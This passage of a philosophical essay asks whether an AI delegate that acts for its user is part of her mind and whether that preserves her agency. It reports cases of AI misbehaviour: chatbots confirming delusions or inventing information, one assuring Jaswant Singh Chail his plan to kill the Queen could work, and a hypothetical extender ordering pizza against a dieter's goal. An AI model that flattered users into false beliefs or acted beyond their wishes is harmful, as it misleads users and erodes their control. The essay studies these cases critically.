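A more informative test would leave the delegate running for a week without access to Ines or any new information about her wishes, then compare its work with an ordinary week's. If the 150 routine decisions came out the same, her current thinking was contributing nothing to them. That would favour the view that the delegate makes these decisions and she depends on it. A defender of the constitution view could reply that her breathing also continues without her attention and is still hers, but breathing does not involve making up her mind.

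The 40 letters would probably be worse without her. This would show that she and the delegate both contribute to them, but removing one of two human collaborators could have the same effect. The case for constitution would be stronger if the delegate responded to her changes of mind without needing a message and took part in her decisions wherever she made them. It would also be stronger if treating the two as one thinker predicted mistakes or successes that treating them as two communicating thinkers could not.

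Even if researchers had all these results, they might still disagree, and their disagreement could be purely verbal. For example, someone who knows how a water bottle fits in its holder on a bicycle, what it is for and how the bicycle rides without it has nothing left to discover about whether the bottle is part of the bicycle. They only have to decide how to use the word "part". The same may be true of Ines's drafts. Two people could agree about everything she and the delegate contribute to a letter and still disagree about whether the delegate is part of her thinking.

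Kaplan denies that the debate is about words, because if extended cognition is true, cognitive scientists have been wrong to assume that thinking happens only in the brain. He is right that choosing between the two views could affect what they study and how they explain it. But it would be much easier to say whether they had been wrong if there were an agreed definition of cognition, and Facchin argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that, given the present state of cognitive science, no one can identify what all and only cognitive processes have in common.

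Apart from the choice of words, the dispute is about which theory will explain more. Rupert expects psychologists to go on explaining people's behaviour by a lasting system inside the skin, while Clark and Chalmers expect a wider notion of the mind to do better. Long-term studies of people who use delegates every day could favour either side. Zhao thinks two or three years of observation would be enough to confirm or refute the predictions of gradual cognitive externalization. But those predictions are mostly about how well AI systems can imitate their users and how much users and systems adapt to each other, and Rupert could accept all of them.

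## Whether preserving agency depends on the answer

Psychologists may need years to find out which theory of the mind explains more, but Ines has to decide sooner how much to delegate. Suppose she is thinking of letting her delegate send half of the 40 drafts without showing them to her first, but worries that she will have less say in her own life. A colleague who has read Clark and Chalmers tells her not to worry, because the delegate is part of her and so the decisions will still be hers.

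### The colleague's argument

Written out, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The delegate is part of Ines.
2. Whatever a part of Ines does, Ines does.
3. So whatever the delegate decides, Ines decides.
4. So Ines keeps all her agency when she moves decisions to the delegate.

Someone who grants that the delegate is part of Ines can still deny that its decisions are hers. If her immune system attacks her joints, she hasn't attacked anything. The colleague could reply that he meant only parts of her mind, but Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, denies that anyone who accepts an extended mind must also accept an extended agent. Even if Ines does decide, it doesn't follow that she keeps all her agency, because people sometimes do things they cannot help doing.

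Companies promise that personal AI will give people more agency, but they don't necessarily use this argument. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement from July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg predicts that people will have "greater agency to improve the world in the directions they choose". He describes an AI that knows its users deeply, understands their goals and helps achieve them, and he wants people to direct it towards what they value. He never claims that the AI will be part of its users. His case depends on the benefit to users and on their power to direct the system. Only the power to direct it has much to do with agency, because a person can benefit without doing anything, as when an uncle pays off her debts without asking.

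A philosophical version does rely on constitution. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, start from Michael Bratman's account of human agency as a set of connected skills, including looking ahead, planning, reflecting and regulating oneself. If tools can be part of the mechanisms behind these skills, they can be part of what makes someone an agent. One of their examples is a person who uses a fitness tracker to set goals, follow her progress and change her habits.

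Clowes and his co-authors do not claim that every such tool preserves agency. They imagine someone who goes on a diet while her AI extender, which has learned from her past orders, keeps showing her takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. Farina and Lavazza are closer to Ines's colleague, since they argue that a deeply integrated device no longer threatens a person's autonomy from outside. But the dieter would be no better off if the extender were part of her, because her own appetite is also part of her and may be the main threat to her diet.

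### A hand, a compulsion, a lawyer and a guardian

Whether something is part of Ines and whether she controls it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

| | Ines controls it | Ines does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Ines | Her trained hand | A compulsion |
| Not part of Ines | A lawyer she can instruct and dismiss | A guardian she cannot remove |

Suppose Ines plays the piano. She plays chords faster than she could choose them one by one, but she can slow down, stop, or practise a passage until she plays it differently. Suppose she also has a compulsion to check the oven, and goes back to the kitchen eleven times before she can leave the house. The urge comes from her own brain, and her own legs carry her there. She badly wants to be able to stop, and hearing that the urge is part of her would not comfort her.

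A client's lawyer is plainly not part of her. If she tells him to refuse any settlement below a certain sum, and he refuses one while she is on a plane, he has carried out her decision, and she can still change her instructions or dismiss him. A court-appointed guardian might refuse the same offer for the same reasons, and might manage her money better than she would, but she would have no say in the refusal and could not dismiss him.

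Ines exercises her agency through the hand and the lawyer, while the compulsion and the guardian restrict it. Control, not parthood, explains this difference. A defender of the parthood explanation could say that the compulsion, like an addict's craving, isn't really part of her as an agent, but that would make control the test of parthood.

A better objection is that the lawyer is a poor substitute for the hand when something matters to people because they do it themselves. If Ines wants to play at her brother's wedding, hiring a pianist won't satisfy her, even one who follows all her instructions. But it isn't enough that a part of her does it. If she played the whole piece while sleepwalking, her own hands would have produced every note, but she would still have missed the wedding she wanted to take part in.

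Ines can also control her hand more easily than her lawyer. She cannot dismiss her hand, but she has little need to because she can stop it at once. The lawyer acts where she cannot see him, so she needs to be able to find out what he did and why, and to dismiss him if she disagrees. She needs both abilities even more with a delegate that makes 150 decisions a week on its own.

The power to withdraw may be weaker than it looks. Telakivi and colleagues point out that people may find it hard to return to habits that take more willpower, that unused abilities fade, and that society may come to depend on a technology so much that it is as hard to live without as a smartphone. If Ines could dismiss her lawyer only by losing her house, he would have almost as much power over her as the guardian does.

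Suppose two women have identical delegates, which they understand and control equally well and could give up equally easily. If a philosopher proved that one delegate was part of its principal and the other was not, the proof would not give either woman any power over her life that she lacked before.

Whether the delegate is part of Ines might still affect who gets credit for its work. A mathematician who wakes up with the solution to a problem has solved it herself, although she took no conscious part, but if a colleague worked it out overnight, the solution is his. So if the delegate is part of Ines, she might deserve credit for a solution it finds while she sleeps, as the mathematician does.

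Treating an AI delegate as part of its user's mind might also make the user to blame for what it does. Clowes and his co-authors imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some candidates. If the system is only a tool, they say, attention seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own cognitive machinery, and she seems responsible for them.

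The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. People are not always to blame for what their own brains produce, for instance when a tumour changes their behaviour, and they are often to blame for using a tool carelessly. Whether the delegate is part of Janet's mind or a tool, she is at fault if she had good reason to suspect bias and never looked, and she has an excuse if nobody could have detected it.

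### Trusting the delegate and checking it

The colleague's argument has another difficulty. Automatic endorsement, one of the trust-and-glue conditions, would help make the delegate part of Ines, but it also weakens her control over it. The more readily she accepts what the delegate does, the stronger the case that it is part of her, and the less likely she is to notice when it does something she would have refused. If she examines its work, she can catch mistakes, but then she is consulting it, as Margondai and colleagues say of anyone who uses a language model well, and it no longer seems to be part of her.

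Margondai and colleagues also report a survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critically they thought. This doesn't show that confidence was the cause, because people may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. But the result is consistent with the idea that trust and scrutiny tend to replace each other.

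A defender could relax the condition to require only trust by default, with checks when something seems wrong or a mistake would be costly. People sometimes check their own memories in this way. On her way to the airport, Ines remembers putting her passport in her bag, but looks anyway. Her memory is still part of her mind when she checks it. The relaxed condition would help with calendar entries, which Ines usually believes, but less with the 40 drafts, because she reads all of them critically.

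Ines could also endorse policies instead of single decisions. Someone who has resolved not to drink on weekdays doesn't reconsider whenever a colleague offers her a beer, and her refusals are still her own. Ines might similarly think hard about a rule once and then let the delegate apply it. This works better the more the rule settles in advance. "Order coffee when there is less than one packet left" leaves the delegate almost nothing to decide, whereas "Decline invitations that clash with something more important" leaves it to judge what is more important, which is the hard part of the decision. Policies therefore work well for the 100 routine decisions that Ines used to make by habit, but poorly for the 50 that require judgment.

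For those, she could check a sample. Suppose the delegate makes three bad decisions a week among the 150, and every Friday Ines reads 15 entries in the log, chosen at random. The probability that she misses all three is

(135 ÷ 150) × (134 ÷ 149) × (133 ÷ 148) ≈ 0.73,

so she has a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Over four such weeks, the chance rises to about 72 per cent, because 0.73 multiplied by itself four times is roughly 0.28. She would probably discover a mistake that the delegate kept repeating, and would probably miss a single disastrous one, so she would do better to read every entry that involved a lot of money or a close friend. She would also have to recognise a bad decision when she saw it, and the log would have to be accurate.

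With good policies and regular checks, Ines can accept most of the delegate's decisions automatically and still keep some control over them as a whole. But these methods don't make the delegate part of her, just as a shop manager's random checks of the till don't make the cashier part of the manager.

### Messages that people regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when people stop checking. It studies 1.5 million conversations that the public had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product.

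In their terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions conflict with those values. They count actions that others take on her behalf, so the definition would cover a delegate. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she is disempowered, even though she could have written a better one herself. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered, and deferring to an expert is not always disempowering.

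To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with no relevant content, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard with only four levels. Because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, most of the ratings concern the potential for disempowerment, such as whether the user was handing over personal decisions.

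Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

A smaller number of conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users had adopted false beliefs. Some ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result, and most continued to hold those beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, users had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached them through, and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

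Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message seldom come back to tell the chatbot. But rating errors could have inflated the figures. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018 per cent. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where people had acted or judged against their own values, and those conversations often included expressions of regret. People's satisfaction with an AI is therefore poor evidence that they are still in charge.

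Critics of extended cognition have a simple account of the regretted messages: the users relied on something outside themselves, didn't check it carefully enough, and sent words that weren't theirs. The messages are harder for defenders to explain, because many of these users accepted drafts at once, with replies such as "perfect", and came back for instructions at every step. That is close to the reliance and automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers describe, so in some cases Claude could reasonably be counted as part of the user's thinking. If it was, then "it wasn't me" is either false or true only in the sense that people mean when they say it about an outburst of temper. Either way, the message did the same damage to the relationship and conflicted just as much with the user's values, and the user still lost their say in it.

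Users who treated the AI as an authority, or who could hardly function without it, also showed more signs of both potential and actual disempowerment. So the attitudes that help to make a tool part of someone may also make it more dangerous to her. The study cannot establish this, because a crisis may lead someone both to rely on a chatbot and to make decisions she later regrets. These users also read and sent the messages themselves, as Ines does with her 40 drafts, rather than using delegates. If a delegate had sent the messages, the users would have lost the chance to stop before sending, and they might have had no conversation in which to express regret.

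A person can rely heavily on AI without losing her judgement. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that companies and regulators too often assume that people who are deeply engaged with AI are confused, and treat what they say about it as a symptom. They are particularly concerned about neurodivergent users. Someone who finds it hard to write a tactful message may express her values better with a script. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by defining disempowerment relative to the user's own values, but a language model, not the user, rated each conversation.

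### Delusions with two contributors

A person's thinking can also go wrong gradually, as the person and the AI each build on what the other has said. Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 spent weeks telling his chatbot companion, Sarai, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin avenging British atrocities. The chatbot assured him he was "well trained" and that the plan could work, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

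Osler calls this a distributed delusion, a false belief that spans a person and an AI system and develops through their interaction. She distinguishes it from the simpler case in which the AI introduces an error that the person then relies on. She treats distribution as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as how much information passes between the two, how much the person trusts the system and how closely the system fits the person.

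If Osler is right, the delusion is a good counterexample to the colleague's argument. The chatbot contributed to Chail's thinking, perhaps as a constituent, and made it worse. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a similar case in which a man named Jari buys a device to improve his memory. It sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never happened, and he eventually starts to base his moral reasoning on them. The better the device fits into his remembering, the harder it is for him to notice.

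Osler also argues that a chatbot serves both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is part of the user. When a married couple agree about what happened on a holiday, each is more confident because the other remembers it too. Hearing only his own opinion repeated would give a man no such reason for confidence. Chail was wrong to treat his chatbot's agreement as independent, since it was responding to what he had told it, but its power to reassure him depended on his taking it to be someone else.

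### Damaging the delegate

Where the boundary falls does affect some moral questions. Clowes and his co-authors imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while Otto is asleep. If the entry is one of Otto's beliefs, the intruder has changed what Otto believes without touching him. Carter and Palermos (2016) conclude in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that if cognition extends into properly integrated gadgets, deliberately harming them should count as personal assault.

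Someone who thinks the notebook is only Otto's property can still regard the intrusion as serious. A climber's rope is not part of her, but a person who cuts it while she is hanging from it is guilty of much more than property damage, because how bad the act is depends largely on what it does to her.

The boundary matters more when the tampering has no effects. Suppose that at midnight a hacker deletes the note saying Ines hates early flights, a backup restores it at one o'clock, and nobody tries to book her a flight in between. This is a minor trespass if the note is only her property. But if the note is one of her preferences, the hacker altered her mind for an hour, which seems to wrong her even though it had no effects. Secretly drugging her in her sleep would also wrong her, even if the drug wore off before she woke.

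Updates raise the same question. Clowes and his co-authors quote Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who compare modifying an AI extender to modifying the brain and say that manufacturers must not update or discontinue one without informed consent. But some updates fix mistakes that users would want fixed, and others protect users from hackers. A provider that wanted to take special care with delegates that are part of their users' minds would also have to watch users closely to find out which of them relied on their delegates in the right way. On either view, a narrower rule seems reasonable, that the provider should tell Ines when it changes how her delegate weighs her preferences, just as a law firm should tell a client when it gives her case to a different lawyer.

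Withdrawal can hurt people as well. Bye and Kuhlmann report that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. Critics cited the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence, but Bye and Kuhlmann reply that the users were reacting coherently to losing something that mattered to them. If the model was part of some of these users, OpenAI took away part of their minds. Otherwise, it ended a service they depended on, which can also be a grave wrong. A clinic that switched off its dialysis machines without warning would be doing something terrible to its patients, even though the machines are not part of them.

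### Testing Ines with or without the delegate

Suppose a new employer wants to know how well Ines writes letters. If the delegate is part of her, a test without it leaves out some of her ability. Otherwise, a test with it measures the delegate's ability as well as hers.

One argument for extended cognition is that it gives people with learning disabilities proper credit for what they can do with their tools. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (2023) argues against this, and against a related argument about whether relying on tools diminishes a person's cognition.

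A fair test doesn't seem to require a theory of the mind. Examiners let drivers wear glasses because they will wear them on the road, not because glasses are parts of eyes. A student who will always have reading software at work has a good claim to use it in the exam. Likewise, the employer should test Ines with the delegate if she will always have it, and without it if she must be able to cope when the provider suspends the service.

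The employer could also test the delegate by itself, in case Ines makes its letters worse. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that people and AI systems working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. They also cite more encouraging evidence about older tools, from two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

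### Whether moral reasons can move the boundary

The cases so far take the boundary as given and ask what follows morally, but some philosophers use ethics to decide where the boundary lies. Farina and Lavazza propose deciding between extended and embedded cognition on ethical grounds, because neither metaphysics nor science has settled the dispute. They prefer the extended view because they think it is more progressive and inclusive, for instance towards people who depend on devices. In *Overcoming Deadlock*, Vold (2019) also argues for the extended view on both ethical and scientific grounds.

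Cassinadri (2022), in *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems*, criticises four of Farina and Lavazza's arguments, which concern legitimate interventions, extended agency, better protection and better treatment. He says that extended cognition has no moral content of its own, because every moral conclusion people draw from it depends on further assumptions. If a device matters to someone, we can ask how others should treat it without first deciding whether it is part of her thinking or only influences her thinking. Farina and Lavazza have replied that they still find the extended view more inclusive and progressive.

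The examples of the rope and the dialysis machine support Cassinadri, as does Janet's case, where counting the device as part of her is not obviously kinder. If a disabled man's device makes a harmful mistake, he may be glad to be able to say that the device made it. More generally, a theory's good effects are not evidence that it is true.

Farina and Lavazza have a stronger case if the dispute is partly about how to define the word "part", because people can choose a definition for practical reasons. When someone sells a house, the law usually counts the fitted cupboards as part of it and a free-standing wardrobe as furniture. Legislators could similarly treat a delegate as part of its principal so that interfering with the delegate carried a heavier penalty.

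That might be a good law, but it wouldn't help Ines's colleague. He can infer that the delegate's decisions are hers only if it is part of her for some independent reason. If legislators call it part of her to protect her agency, they have not shown that she exercises any agency through it. She could have the law's full protection against hackers and still not know what her delegate had written to her clients.
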